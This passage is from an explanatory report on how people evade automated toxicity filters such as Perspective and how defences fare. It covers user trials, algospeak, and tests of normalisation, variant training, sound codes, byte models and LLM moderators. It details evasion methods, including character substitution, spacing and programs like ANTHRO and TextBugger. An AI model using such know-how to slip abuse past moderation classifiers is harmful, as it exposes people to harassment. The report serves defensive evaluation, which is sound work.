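OpenWeb then read hundreds of the edited comments. Of those who edited, 45 percent removed or replaced the offensive part and 8 percent rewrote the whole comment. Simon also lists people who "tricked the automated system", for example by putting spaces between the letters of an insult, but gives no figure for them. Arielle Pardes reported in a *Wired* article, reposted by the blog Quiziosity (2020), that about a quarter of those who revised their comments changed the spelling or spacing of an offensive word to get around the filter. The rest changed the wrong part of the comment or used the edit to complain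 about the warning.

For every 100 people who saw a warning, about 18 reworded their comment and eight or nine disguised theirs. OpenWeb's head of product, Ido Goldberg, told Pardes that the company had seen some attempts to trick the system, "but not as much as we thought".

Rewording didn't always make a comment civil. In one of Simon's examples of removing the offensive part, the commenter deletes an abbreviated swear word from a sentence about Barack Obama but still calls him a liar. In the example of a complete rewrite, the commenter replaces a string of insults with a shorter message telling someone they are headed to hell.

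OpenWeb also reports that 54 percent of the edits made a comment "immediately permissible", meaning that the system published it or sent it to a moderator instead of rejecting it automatically. These comments could include insults disguised well enough to evade Perspective. The share of comments approved across the community, the trial's main result, rose by 2.5 to 4.5 percent, but successful disguises would also raise the approval rate. The company claims a 12.5 percent increase in "civil and thoughtful" comments without explaining how it identified them. These figures also call for caution because OpenWeb was testing a feature that it went on to offer to publishers.

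A smaller result that Pardes mentions may have the same problem. The Southeast Missourian, a newspaper, reduced "very toxic" comments by 96 percent with real-time feedback based on Perspective. If Perspective's scores also determined which comments counted as very toxic, the reduction includes any comments that no longer scored as very toxic but that readers would still have found very toxic.

### Twitter's trial

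Twitter ran a larger trial from 26 February to 8 April 2021 and published much more about it. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, describe how the company randomly assigned 219,052 users to two equal groups. In one group, anyone about to send an English reply that Twitter's own classifier considered offensive saw a prompt with buttons to edit the tweet, delete it or send it. The other group never saw the prompt. (All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, and Twitter paid for the research.)

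Users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies during the trial, 6.4 percent fewer than the control group's 6.20. The total number of replies didn't change significantly. Users sent 69 percent of the prompted tweets unchanged, revised 22 percent and cancelled 9 percent.

The researchers labelled 100 of the revised tweets by comparing each draft with what the user posted. By majority label, 37 had become milder and 18 had only disguised a rude word, for instance with asterisks or a phonetic spelling. Nine abbreviated the word, and nine replaced one attack with another. In 23, the offensive part hadn't meaningfully changed, and three had become worse.

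The table puts the two trials on the same scale by multiplying the share of each kind of edit by the share of people who made an edit, or of tweets that were edited.

| Response per 100 warnings | OpenWeb | Twitter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posted without changes | 54 | 69 |
| Gave up or cancelled | 12 | 9 |
| Made milder or rewrote | 18 | 8 |
| Only disguised the wording | 8 or 9 | 4 |
| Edited in some other way | 7 or 8 | 10 |

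The apparent difference in the share of disguises may be partly chance. With 18 disguises in a sample of 100 edits, the true share could plausibly be from 12 to 27 percent, and OpenWeb's was about 25 percent. Twitter's researchers also counted abbreviations separately, so the categories differ.

Few of the milder tweets had become entirely inoffensive. Outside annotators judged 1,113 of the edited tweets without seeing the drafts, and a majority called 34 percent of them non-toxic. Katsaros and colleagues conclude that about 7 percent of all prompted tweets became inoffensive. That is slightly generous, because the same kind of annotators had judged 5 percent of prompt-eligible tweets non-toxic before the trial, when nobody had edited anything. Allowing for those leaves an improvement of about 29 percentage points among edited tweets, or six in every 100 prompted ones. (This assumes that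 the drafts people chose to edit were as likely to be toxic as the rest.)

### Did the disguises work?

Katsaros and colleagues used the classifier to count offensive replies, so an offensive tweet that scored below its threshold because of a few asterisks would look like an improvement. They don't report how often this happened, but their figures can be used to set a rough upper limit on its effect.

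The prompted group wrote 212,848 eligible tweets, or 1.94 per user. Users revised 22 percent of these, and 18 percent of the revisions were disguises, which gives

1.94 × 0.22 × 0.18 ≈ 0.08 disguised tweets per user.

Measured offensive replies fell by 0.40 per user. Even if every disguise had fooled the classifier, disguises made in response to a prompt would account for only about a fifth of that fall, or nearly 30 percent if abbreviations are included. Most of the improvement must therefore have had other causes.

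Part of the prompts' effect came from later tweets. Compared with the control group, 4.3 percent fewer prompted users wrote a second tweet eligible for a prompt, and 12.9 percent fewer wrote a fifth. Katsaros and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompts had a lasting effect on behaviour, which is probably right for many users. But users who had learned to disguise abusive words with asterisks from the start would also stop triggering prompts, and there is no way to tell from the trial which users did this and which became less abusive.

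Other people's replies offer a partial check on whether prompted users merely respelled their insults, because readers can usually recognize a disguised insult. Among replies to the prompted group's eligible tweets, 2.9 percent were offensive, compared with 3.1 percent in the control group. The difference is small but statistically significant (p = 0.02), and it would be hard to explain if the prompted users had only changed their spelling.

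Neither trial shows how many disguised comments got past the software. In OpenWeb's trial, 53 percent of edits reworded the comment and 54 percent became permissible, but these similar figures don't establish that nearly all the honest edits passed and nearly all the disguises failed. The first figure comes from people reading a sample and the second from the system's decisions, so they may cover different comments. Some honest edits could have failed while an equal number of disguises passed.

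### Why people disguise a word they could have posted

A Twitter user who saw the prompt could send the original tweet by pressing a button, so they didn't need to disguise anything to publish it. Some people may have misunderstood the prompt or worried about a later penalty. Others probably used asterisks as newspapers do, to make a swear word a little less offensive. The researchers classed these edits as equally offensive, which is fair from the target's point of view, but the users may have meant them as a concession.

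OpenWeb's users had more reason to evade the software, because it could still reject a comment they posted despite the warning. Some seem to have mistaken the warning for a rejection, which would explain why 18 percent reposted the same text. Users on the two platforms could therefore have different motives for the same edit, such as replacing a letter with an asterisk.

People often disguise words for reasons unrelated to filters. Researchers who study abuse, for example, often disguise the offensive words they print. *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (2022) surveyed how 150 scientific publications reported profanity and proposed common rules to keep papers formal but readable. According to the paper, some censored slurs are impossible to decipher for readers who don't know their history.

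Sood and colleagues point out that someone who stretches the vowel in a swear word may be emphasising it or trying to avoid detection. A researcher would need the commenter's earlier draft, the commenter's own explanation or a comparison with similar people who faced no filter to tell which. Collections of public comments usually include none of these.

### Rewriting with the score in view

In a laboratory study, Wright and colleagues tested what happens when users can see the toxicity score of their own text. The study helps explain why a falling score can mislead a platform. They built a tool that displayed the score as the user typed, highlighted the words responsible and suggested replacements. The score came from a model they had trained on Jigsaw's public Wikipedia comments, so the study did not test Perspective itself.

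Fifty crowd workers each edited four toxic comments in an ordinary text editor and then four with the tool. The model still flagged 9.9 percent of the comments edited without the tool, but only 2.4 percent of those edited with it. The researchers then asked 1,458 other people to compare the edits. On average, these people rated the comments edited with the tool as more toxic, though both sets preserved the original meaning equally well.

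The tool may have caused this by steering people towards particular words. It suggested only words that lowered the score, and some of these were probably words that readers found rude but the model didn't detect. People editing without the tool had to rely on their own sense of what was offensive. A simpler possibility is that people were getting tired, since everyone used the tool second.

Several participants soon concluded that the model reacted to individual words more than to meaning. One tried an affectionate sentence containing a swear word, which scored 100 percent, and then a polite hope that someone wouldn't wake up the next day, which scored 2 percent without any misspelling. A writer who can see the score may well discover that polite hostility evades the filter better than adding a letter to a word.

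### Algospeak

Many people on TikTok disguise words that aren't abusive, a practice known as algospeak (from "algorithm" and "speak"). *Stronger Together* (2025) gives examples including the respelling "seggs" for "sex" and the new word "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide".

Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) conducted qualitative interviews for *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* and found that people used algospeak to avoid what they saw as unjust penalties for posting about harmless subjects. These penalties included shadowbanning, in which a platform quietly shows someone's posts to fewer people. Algospeak helped them avoid these penalties but often made it harder to make good videos.

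News organisations also disguise words to avoid automated filters. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle explains that TikTok sometimes flagged the broadcaster's videos about drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Her team now replaces letters with numbers and symbols such as asterisks. It avoids substitute words because these can be specific to one language or group, and Deutsche Welle works in 32 languages.

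These accounts are good evidence that moderation changes how people write, because the writers explain their reasons, but they are weaker evidence that the changes work. A creator whose video stays up after she writes "seggs" doesn't know whether TikTok would have removed it if she had written "sex". Interviews also can't show what share of TikTok's users write this way.

People may change their wording because of what they believe a filter does. *Among the New Words*, an article in the journal *American Speech*, describes people avoiding words that they assume a platform has banned, along with related ones, "just in case". A word can therefore acquire a disguised form even if no platform has ever restricted it. Toxicity services then receive more harmless posts with odd spellings, including some by journalists.

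### When a disguise becomes a community's style

Spellings adopted to evade a filter can become a sign of belonging to a group. In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) studied more than two million Instagram posts from a community that shares content promoting eating disorders, and found that altered spellings became more frequent over time. The increase could have come from people evading hashtag restrictions or from members' growing preference for the group's own spellings. The researchers introduce the spellings as one of the practices that help communities build solidarity and set themselves apart from outsiders.

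A rise over time can't distinguish between these explanations. That would require comparing hashtags that a platform restricted with similar ones it left alone, before and after the restriction. Even then, a ban might start a habit that people keep for social reasons, in which case lifting the ban wouldn't bring the old spelling back.

*Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a cycle in which platforms ban terms, users form new ones to get around the bans, and some of the communication moves into images and sound. Members of the pro-eating disorder community recognise certain pictures as references to its ideals, while outsiders see nothing unusual in them. A service that scores only text can't detect these references.

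Shared knowledge also separates algospeak from the output of a program that swaps letters. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes algospeak as organic, community-driven and reliant on shared context, and proposes a measure of the point at which readers stop understanding it. That point depends on the reader. Regular TikTok users have seen "unalive" many times and understand it immediately, but someone new to the platform may have to work it out.

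### Coded words with ordinary spellings

Dog whistles rely even more on shared knowledge. *Stronger Together* defines them as coded or indirect language in political messages that attracts support from one group without provoking an opposing one. The speaker can fall back on the innocent literal meaning if anyone objects.

In 2020, after the killing of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man, some white supremacist groups online began using an everyday word in place of well-known racial slurs, according to Pardes. She writes that such patterns largely escape automated filters, though she gives no scores. A model may learn to catch the new use once people have labelled enough examples, but it may then also start flagging harmless uses of the word.

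*Stronger Together* gives "Leon Skum", an anagram of Elon Musk, as an example of people avoiding someone's name. People may write it to keep their posts out of searches for his name, or because they find it funny. *Stronger Together* suggests that linguists could identify the intention behind a dog whistle by using software to group texts by topic and then closely reading the surrounding discussion. This is slow and needs context that a toxicity score leaves out.

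## Tests of countermeasures

A service may never recognise a dog whistle without its context, but the meaning of an altered spelling such as "stuppid" can be worked out almost entirely from the word itself. Researchers have tested four ways to help software interpret such spellings. One corrects the text before the model scores it, and another adds altered spellings to the model's training data. The other two replace the words in the model's input with codes for their sounds or with raw bytes.

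A defence that catches more disguised insults may not be worthwhile if it also flags more harmless comments with unusual spellings. As an illustration with invented rates, take the news site from the earlier example, with 500 toxic and 9,500 acceptable comments a day, and suppose that 5 percent of each group contain odd spellings, or 25 toxic comments and 475 acceptable ones. If a new defence raises the share of these toxic comments that the service catches from 55 to 75 percent, moderators see five more of them a day. If it also raises the share of oddly spelled acceptable comments that the service flags from 5 to 20 percent, moderators see about 71 more false alarms a day. A test on toxic text alone would not detect those false alarms.

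Evasive spellings also change, so the most useful test of a defence would use variants that appeared after its developers finished it. Researchers have mostly had to approximate this by leaving some kinds of alteration out of development and saving them for the test.

### Correcting the text first

Normalisation converts altered text back to standard spelling before the model scores it. A website can add this step itself, without access to the model.

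In *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) tested Perspective on altered versions of 24 toxic comments from the service's demonstration page. A program produced 1,000 altered versions of each at two levels of severity, mostly by replacing letters with similar-looking characters, as in "!d10ts", and sometimes by inserting punctuation or repeating a letter. Perspective's average score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments at the milder level and for 22 at the more severe level.

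Their filter searched each comment for possible altered forms of words on a list of toxic terms and replaced them with the standard spellings. With the filter, the average score was within 0.03 of the original for 21 comments at the milder level and 20 at the more severe one. The largest shortfall was 0.26.

That is close to a complete repair, but the filter had a large advantage. The researchers built its word list by checking every word in the same 24 comments and keeping those that Perspective scored above 0.5, so the list already contained the words that the program would alter. They also designed the filter for the three kinds of alteration that the program made, and left swapped letters, as in "stupdi", to future work. On a real site, someone would have to list every insult that people disguise and keep the list up to date.

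The extra step nearly doubled the processing time, although some of the delay may have come from calling two separate web services. The researchers didn't test the filter on harmless comments with odd spelling or punctuation. A filter that ignores spaces and punctuation between letters could find "moron" in "Bring rum, or on Friday we'll have nothing to drink", unless it also checks where words begin and end.

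A second filter deleted negated insults. It reduced "If they voted for Hilary they are NOT idiots" to "If they voted for Hilary they are", and the toxicity score fell from 86 percent to 25 percent. The new score is more sensible, but it applies to an incomplete sentence rather than the original comment.

The same difficulties appear in a much newer test. *Baszta* (2026) presents a classifier that sorts harmful Polish text into five categories, including hate and vulgarity. Altering the characters in test prompts changed 8.7 percent of its predictions, and cleaning the text first reduced this to 3.0 percent. The developers call the test a "partly closed loop", presumably because the cleaning rules and the alterations had something in common. On the Polish version of HateCheck, which other researchers wrote, the classifier recognised only 41 percent of the hateful cases with spaces added inside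 words. (That figure may be for the classifier without the cleaning step.)

The developers found that their main test set gave misleading results because it contained no harmless text. With thresholds chosen to suit this set, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.93 on it, pooled across the categories, but flagged every harmless text they gave it. New thresholds, chosen using a mixture of harmful and harmless text, cut the false alarm rate to 5.5 percent and lowered the F1 score on the original set to 0.78.

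### Three correctors against four programs

Le and colleagues tested three correctors together: one that removed accents, one that converted look-alike characters to ordinary letters, and NeuSpell, a neural spelling corrector. They then ran ANTHRO and the three programs that invent spellings against BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on three datasets. The table shows how many of the toxic texts the classifiers originally caught got past them after alteration, averaged over the six combinations of classifier and dataset.

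| Program | No correction | Accents and look-alikes corrected | Spelling corrected as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VIPER (accents) | 54% | 9% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug (look-alikes) | 51% | 4% | 2% |
| TextBugger (imitation typing errors) | 81% | 81% | 66% |
| ANTHRO (collected spellings) | 80% | 81% | 74% |

Accents and look-alike characters were easy to reverse, since each one usually stands for a single known letter. VIPER got almost every text past RoBERTa, but removing the accents cut its success rate to about 10 percent. Misspellings are harder to reverse because a corrector has to guess which word the writer meant. NeuSpell lowered TextBugger's success rate by about 15 percentage points and ANTHRO's by half as much.

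Le and colleagues attribute this gap to NeuSpell and TextBugger both relying on fixed rules, such as swapping neighbouring letters, whereas people's spellings are more varied. Their detailed results suggest that a better explanation may be capitals in odd places, which only ANTHRO supplied and which NeuSpell may have left alone. With the BERT classifier, which ignores capitals, NeuSpell reduced the success of both TextBugger and ANTHRO by about 12 points. With RoBERTa, which doesn't ignore them, it reduced TextBugger's by 18 points and ANTHRO's by only 3. If collected spellings were just harder to correct, ANTHRO should have kept its advantage with both classifiers.

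ANTHRO's success rate after all three corrections, 73.7 percent before rounding, doesn't mean that correctors miss three-quarters of human-written variants. Because the program can keep trying, it needs only one good variant that the corrector misses. If a corrector repairs a share c of variants and the program can try k of them, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − c^k.

A corrector that repairs 76 percent of variants would let at least one of five through about 75 percent of the time, but would miss only 24 percent of the variants written by people who made a single attempt. (The formula assumes that success with one variant is independent of success with another, and a surviving variant must still lower the score.)

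Ye and colleagues tested four correctors, which restored 58 to 76 percent of the human-written variants in NoisyHate. In the earlier test on this dataset, altering one word made Perspective miss 142 more sentences per thousand. If repaired sentences scored like the originals and the others still caused misses at the same rate, the best corrector would cut those extra misses to 34 per thousand and the worst to 60. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a spelling too strange for a corrector to repair is also more likely to get past Perspective. All the test sentences were toxic, so the results do not show how often the correctors would damage harmless ones.

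Language models can also restore spelling. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, compared them with people on heavily altered Korean sentences. They scored the results with chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short runs of characters the restored sentence shares with the original. Three native speakers averaged 82. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, scored 53 with five examples in the prompt. Three smaller models that the researchers trained for the task scored between 34 and 40.

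A program had altered those sentences using rules based on real Korean reviews. The three trained models scored 5 to 14 points lower on 144 altered reviews that people had posted. They still did better than they had without the training, so training on rule-made alterations partly carried over to real ones.

### Corrections that remove the insult

A corrector can restore the correct word but remove the insult. Converting "democRATs" to lower case gives "democrats", which loses the "RAT" that the capitals picked out. "The democRATs won again" then becomes a plain report of an election result, and the service will rightly give it a low toxicity score.

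A site could score both the original and the corrected text and use the higher score. The model could then use any information in the capitals and also detect insults that the correction revealed. However, a harmless comment would have two chances of scoring above the threshold. If the model flagged 5 percent of acceptable comments in each version, it would flag between 5 and 10 percent overall, depending on how many were flagged in both. The site would also need to score each altered comment twice.

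Unusual capitals and spellings can also be part of a name, a joke or a dialect, and a corrector that changes them may produce a word the writer never intended.

### Training on collected variants

Developers can train the model on altered spellings instead of changing the text. Le and colleagues collected variants from 34 million news comments and trained a BERT classifier on equal numbers of ordinary texts and texts altered with those variants. They also built a model that takes sound codes as input instead of spellings. The table shows the share of previously caught texts that got past each of these two models, an undefended BERT classifier, and a BERT classifier protected by the three correctors. The combined program could choose from both TextBugger's invented spellings and ANTHRO's collected ones.

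| Defence | ANTHRO, toxic comments | ANTHRO, cyberbullying | Combined program, toxic comments | Combined program, cyberbullying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72% | 71% | 82% | 88% |
| Three correctors | 65% | 60% | 85% | 84% |
| Training on variants | 41% | 35% | 72% | 67% |
| Sound codes | 14% | 15% | 86% | 92% |

Training on variants roughly halved ANTHRO's success and was the best of these defences against the combined program, which still got about seven in ten texts past the trained classifier. That test was severe because the program could keep trying, and the classifier did better when a program inserted human-written variants at random. On the 200 toxic comments used to test Perspective, the classifier outperformed Perspective by 3 to 14 percent. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the sample included no harmless misspellings for the classifier to flag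 by mistake.

Not all the variants in the test were new to the classifier. The researchers kept the news comments used for training separate from the texts that supplied ANTHRO's spellings, but people write the same misspellings in many places. In their earlier count, 56 percent of ANTHRO's spellings of offensive words also occurred in a collection of 34 million news comments, apparently the one that supplied the training comments. The results therefore combine spellings that the classifier could have learned in training with spellings that were new to it, and the researchers give no separate figures for the two groups.

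Lee and colleagues did include harmless altered text in their Korean experiment. Their dataset, KOTOX, pairs neutral sentences with toxic ones and alters both in the same ways. They trained three classifiers and tested them on ordinary and altered sentences. The strongest was a multilingual model, which had these F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Training data | Ordinary sentences | Altered sentences |
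| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sentences | 95.1 | 53.7 |
| Altered sentences | 96.3 | 89.6 |
| Both | 96.2 | 88.1 |

Since half of the altered sentences are neutral, a classifier that flagged every odd spelling would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 score of about 67. The trained model did far better, so it must have learned to distinguish altered insults from altered harmless text. Training on altered sentences also slightly improved its performance on ordinary ones, possibly because the dataset's three altered versions of each sentence gave it more examples.

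This is the best evidence that training on variants need not cause many false alarms. But the same rules produced the altered sentences for both training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would handle kinds of alteration it wasn't trained on.

### Alterations that arrive later

Trained classifiers handle new kinds of alteration poorly. *ContiGuard* trained classifiers on one of DynEscape's nine types of program-generated alteration and tested them on the other eight. The classifiers did well on the type they were trained on and worse on almost all the others, often no better than guessing. A detector trained on repeated letters, as in "iiiddiott", could still fail on "id10t".

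Retraining a classifier whenever a new type of evasion appears can make it less accurate on earlier types. When the researchers added the nine types one after another, a classifier with no protection against this loss was 84 percent accurate after the first type and 78 percent after the ninth. Training on all nine types together gave 86 percent accuracy, but a website can't do that until all nine exist.

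ContiGuard is designed to learn new types of alteration without forgetting the old ones. A language model first writes notes on what an altered text probably means and why it might be toxic, and the detector uses these notes along with the text. Each update also retrains the detector on saved examples of earlier alterations. Another step strengthens the features that help the detector separate toxic from harmless text and weakens those that don't. After training on all nine types, ContiGuard was 86.5 percent accurate, or 82 percent without the notes.

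For comparison, Perspective was 65 percent accurate on DynEscape, down from about 87 percent on the unaltered text, and OpenAI's moderation service was 63 percent accurate. These figures exaggerate how badly the services would do on ordinary traffic, because the researchers kept only altered texts that had already evaded detectors. ContiGuard had also trained on the same types of alteration, while the two services had not.

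The researchers altered harmless text as well as toxic text, so that detectors couldn't use the alteration as a clue. They report only accuracy, which combines missed toxic texts with wrongly flagged harmless ones, although the two errors would affect a website very differently. On a set that is half toxic, a detector with 86.5 percent accuracy could miss 27 percent of the toxic texts and flag no harmless ones, or catch every toxic text and flag 27 percent of the harmless ones.

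The researchers also tested ContiGuard on NoisyHate's human-written variants, which they hadn't used for training. It caught a larger share than Perspective, which caught 67.2 percent. This is encouraging evidence that training on program-made alterations helps a detector catch spellings people actually use. But NoisyHate's altered sentences are all toxic, so this test, too, can't show whether ContiGuard simply flags more text, toxic or not. The dataset also dates from 2023, so the test doesn't cover spellings that people began using after the researchers trained the detector.

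Training on less data sometimes improved results on NoisyHate. The researchers suggest that DynEscape's alterations are more extreme than the ones people write, so a detector that learns them too closely becomes worse at recognising milder ones. If so, a website that trains its detector on extreme alterations could make it worse at catching everyday misspellings.

Updates needn't require much computing. Learning each new type of alteration took about nine minutes with a fifth of the training data. On a real site, noticing a new type and then collecting and labelling enough examples of it would take longer. A version that scores text without the language model could process about 220 texts a second.

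*Baszta* reports that a classifier showed no loss of performance on an adversarial test set compared with the ordinary version. A data check then found that 765 of the 900 adversarial texts had also been in the training data. The paper attributes the result to memorisation and excludes it.

### Reading words by sound

Le and colleagues converted each word to a code for its sound, using the same method ANTHRO uses to group spellings, and trained a neural network on the codes. A misspelling that doesn't change a word's pronunciation should not affect such a model. They proposed this approach for developers who have no collection of variants to train on.

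The sound model was by far the best defence against ANTHRO, which got only 14 percent of toxic comments, 15 percent of cyberbullying texts and 2 percent of hate speech past it. This result was almost guaranteed because ANTHRO uses only spellings that share a sound code with the original word, so the model usually receives the same input before and after the alteration. ANTHRO's few successes may have come from small differences between its codes and the model's.

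A few examples, using standard Soundex digits and keeping each word's first two letters, show the strengths and weaknesses of this approach:

| Spelling | Code | What the model receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dumb | DU510 | The code for "dumb" |
| dummb | DU510 | The same code |
| dub | DU100 | A different code |
| stupid | ST130 | The code for "stupid" |
| stepped | ST130 | The same code as for "stupid" |

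"Dummb" has the same code as "dumb", but "dub", one of TextBugger's versions of the word, loses the "m" and gets a different code, which no longer links it to "dumb". The combined program did so well because it could use TextBugger's spellings whenever ANTHRO's failed. It got 86 percent of toxic comments and 92 percent of cyberbullying texts past the sound model, slightly more than it got past BERT with no defence.

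ANTHRO also leaves out human-written variants that change the sound code, such as "derty", so its low success rate probably overstates how well a sound model would handle everything people write.

A model that reads only codes will probably misclassify some harmless text. It can distinguish "You stepped on my foot" from "You stupid on my foot" only because the second sentence makes little sense, which it has to infer from the codes for the other words. The codes also omit the capitals in "democRATs". Le and colleagues give no false-positive rate for the model on harmless misspellings. Their coding method is designed for English, so a service covering Perspective's 18 languages would need different rules for many of them.

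A model based on sound might still be useful alongside one based on spelling, since the two make different mistakes. The KOTOX results offer some support for using sound. After training, one of the Korean classifiers misclassified 27 percent of the sentences with sound-based alterations, compared with 35 percent of those with rearranged syllables or spacing.

### Reading bytes

Lees and colleagues tested Perspective's byte-level model on altered text. They took English comments from the Civil Comments collection and randomly replaced letters with substitutes from a list they wrote by hand. For example, an "a" might become "4" or "@", and a vowel might disappear. They raised the chance of replacing each letter from 0 to 50 percent in steps of 10 percentage points.

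One test compared the smaller byte-level model with the existing Perspective service, a word-piece model trained on comments, and a small version of mT5, Google's multilingual model. None had been trained specifically on these alterations. All four had similar AUCs on the unaltered comments and did worse as the number of replacements increased. The byte-level model did best at every level of alteration.

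These comments are much more heavily altered than most that people write. At the 10 percent level, a five-letter word such as "idiot" has a 59 percent chance of remaining intact (0.9 multiplied by itself five times). The chance falls to 17 percent at the 30 percent level and 3 percent at the 50 percent level. The program also alters "because" as readily as an insult, whereas the people in Aggarwal and Zesch's study chose the offensive words. Jigsaw's researchers wanted a difficult, controlled comparison between models, and acknowledged that the test wasn't meant to represent a realistic range of attempts to fool a classifier.

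The researchers then gave the byte-level model extra training on comments with 30 percent of their letters replaced. Its AUC returned to 86.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, which they describe as a full recovery. With the same training, mT5 reached 84.5, about two points below its result on unaltered text. Reading bytes helped, but after this training the byte-level model led by only 1.5 points. A developer who already has a good word-piece model might gain more by improving its training data than by switching to a byte-level model.

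The AUC partly reflects how harmless text is scored, because Jigsaw altered harmless comments as well as toxic ones, but it doesn't depend on a threshold. Suppose that altering a comment always adds 0.2 to its score. A harmless comment rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and a toxic one from 0.7 to 0.9, so their order and the AUC stay the same. However, a site with a threshold of 0.5 would start flagging the harmless comment. To detect this, the researchers would have needed to report false positives at a fixed threshold or mix altered and unaltered comments in one test.

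The first part of the experiment tested the models on alterations they hadn't specifically trained on, although some may have appeared in Perspective's traffic. The recovery to 86.0 is weaker evidence of how well the models would handle future spellings, because the extra training used the same kind of substitutions as the test.

A comment also takes longer to process as bytes than as words or word pieces, because it contains many more bytes. On Jigsaw's hardware, a plain byte-level model completed 18.3 training steps a second. Grouping the bytes into blocks raised this to 26.5, and removing the part that generates text raised it to 32.9. The larger version completed 15.0. These are training speeds, but the researchers say they correlate with how quickly a model returns scores. However, with bytes, developers no longer have to keep each model matched to the right vocabulary, and they can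 maintain one model for many languages.

The experiment with extra training on altered comments used the smaller version, so the recovery to 86.0 is not a result for the larger model that websites received.

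## Tests of large language models as moderators

When Perspective closes, a website can switch to another scoring service or to a language-model moderator, a large language model that judges each comment against a written policy. These models have learned from large amounts of web text, including misspellings, so they might recognise "stuppid" without a spelling corrector or extra training. In tests, some models come close to doing this, but others lose a third or more of their correct decisions when the writing is altered.

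### What can replace Perspective

The closest substitute for Jigsaw's Perspective is OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which is also free. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, lists 13 categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm and violence. For each one, the endpoint returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1. No category covers rudeness or swearing in general, so "That's a stupid argument" could be toxic by Jigsaw's definition without fitting any of OpenAI's categories. A site that moves from Perspective has to choose new thresholds and may have to adjust them later, because OpenAI warns that scores can shift when it upgrades the model.

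Free accounts can send 250 requests a minute and 5,000 a day, according to OpenAI's *omni-moderation-latest* page. The news site in the earlier example, with 10,000 comments a day, would exceed the daily limit if it sent one comment per request. OpenAI raises the limits for accounts that use its services more and spend more on them.

Hartmann and colleagues object that the endpoint offers only one model name, "omni-moderation-latest", and that the model it refers to may change. This objection is partly out of date or incomplete, since OpenAI also lists a version dated 26 September 2024 that researchers can request to keep their results comparable. But they can use that version only while OpenAI keeps it running, and the company shut off its older text-only moderation models in October 2025.

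OpenAI's moderation endpoint is the same general kind of tool as Perspective. Its model learned from labelled real-world examples and synthetic text, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). It also seems about as vulnerable to disguised words, since its accuracy on the altered texts in DynEscape was almost the same as Perspective's.

Detoxify is free software that a site can run on its own computers, but it covers only seven languages. It was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, so it uses Jigsaw's concept of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues call it the most used open alternative. They also quote a warning in its documentation that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone.

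Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are open-weight guard models, meaning that they were trained for moderation and anyone can download them. They take a policy as input along with the text. In October 2025, OpenAI released two newer models of this kind, called gpt-oss-safeguard. The smaller one fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed, so a small publisher could run it on one well-equipped computer.

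A site can also write instructions for a general model such as Gemini. A reply on Discourse's plugin page says that customers already use such a feature, and that it can do everything the Perspective plugin did and adapt to each community. One forum owner there complained that Gemini Flash 2.0 wasn't good enough for their community, and was told to try a newer version.

### Judging against a written policy

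OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a trained scoring model is never given the rule it is supposed to apply and has to infer it from thousands of texts that people have labelled.

Suppose a site wants to remove insults aimed at people, such as "You are an idiot", but keep rude remarks about arguments, such as "That's a stupid argument". Jigsaw's raters would probably have marked both as toxic. To teach a scoring model the difference, the site would have to label many examples of each and retrain the model. The site could give a language-model moderator the rule in one sentence and revise that sentence quickly.

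For its *Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI gave several models multiple policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3 percent, the smaller one 43.6 percent, and the general model gpt-5-thinking 43.2 percent. These scores understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. A model with an independent 86 percent chance of judging each of five policies correctly would get all five right only 47 percent of the time. Still, OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

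The policy approach also takes more computing power per comment, because a large model has to process the policy along with each one and often writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI says this makes it hard to check everything on a platform. It runs small, fast classifiers first and has the language model review only what they select. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16 percent of total computing power in some of its recent product launches.

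Running a small classifier first limits how much disguised abuse the language model can catch. If the classifier passes on a share a of the disguised insults, and the language model catches a share b of those, the site catches

a × b.

Perspective caught 76 percent of HateCheck's misspelled cases. If a site used a classifier like that as a first stage and sent only the text it flagged to a language model, the site would catch at most 76 percent of those cases, even if the language model understood every misspelling. OpenAI sets its first stage to miss as little as possible, which usually means sending more harmless text to the expensive second stage.

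Consistency also becomes harder to maintain. Two sites that use the same model with different policies are measuring different things, and a site that rewrites its policy can no longer compare its counts of abusive comments from before and after the change. Hartmann and colleagues point out that people track prompt versions no more carefully than companies tracked model versions. They advise researchers to use open-weight models with clear version numbers and to publish their prompts and settings.

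A language-model moderator can give reasons for its decisions, which Perspective couldn't. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that isn't in the policy. Human moderators should therefore treat the reasons with some care and check that any rule the model cites exists.

### Ordinary misspellings

Language models handle ordinary spelling mistakes fairly well. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites translation tests by Pan and colleagues in which GPT-4 was almost as resilient to misspellings as people. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, tested nine smaller models on real mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history. Across three language tasks and six languages, the models' average scores were 2.3 to 4.3 percentage points lower on the misspelled text.

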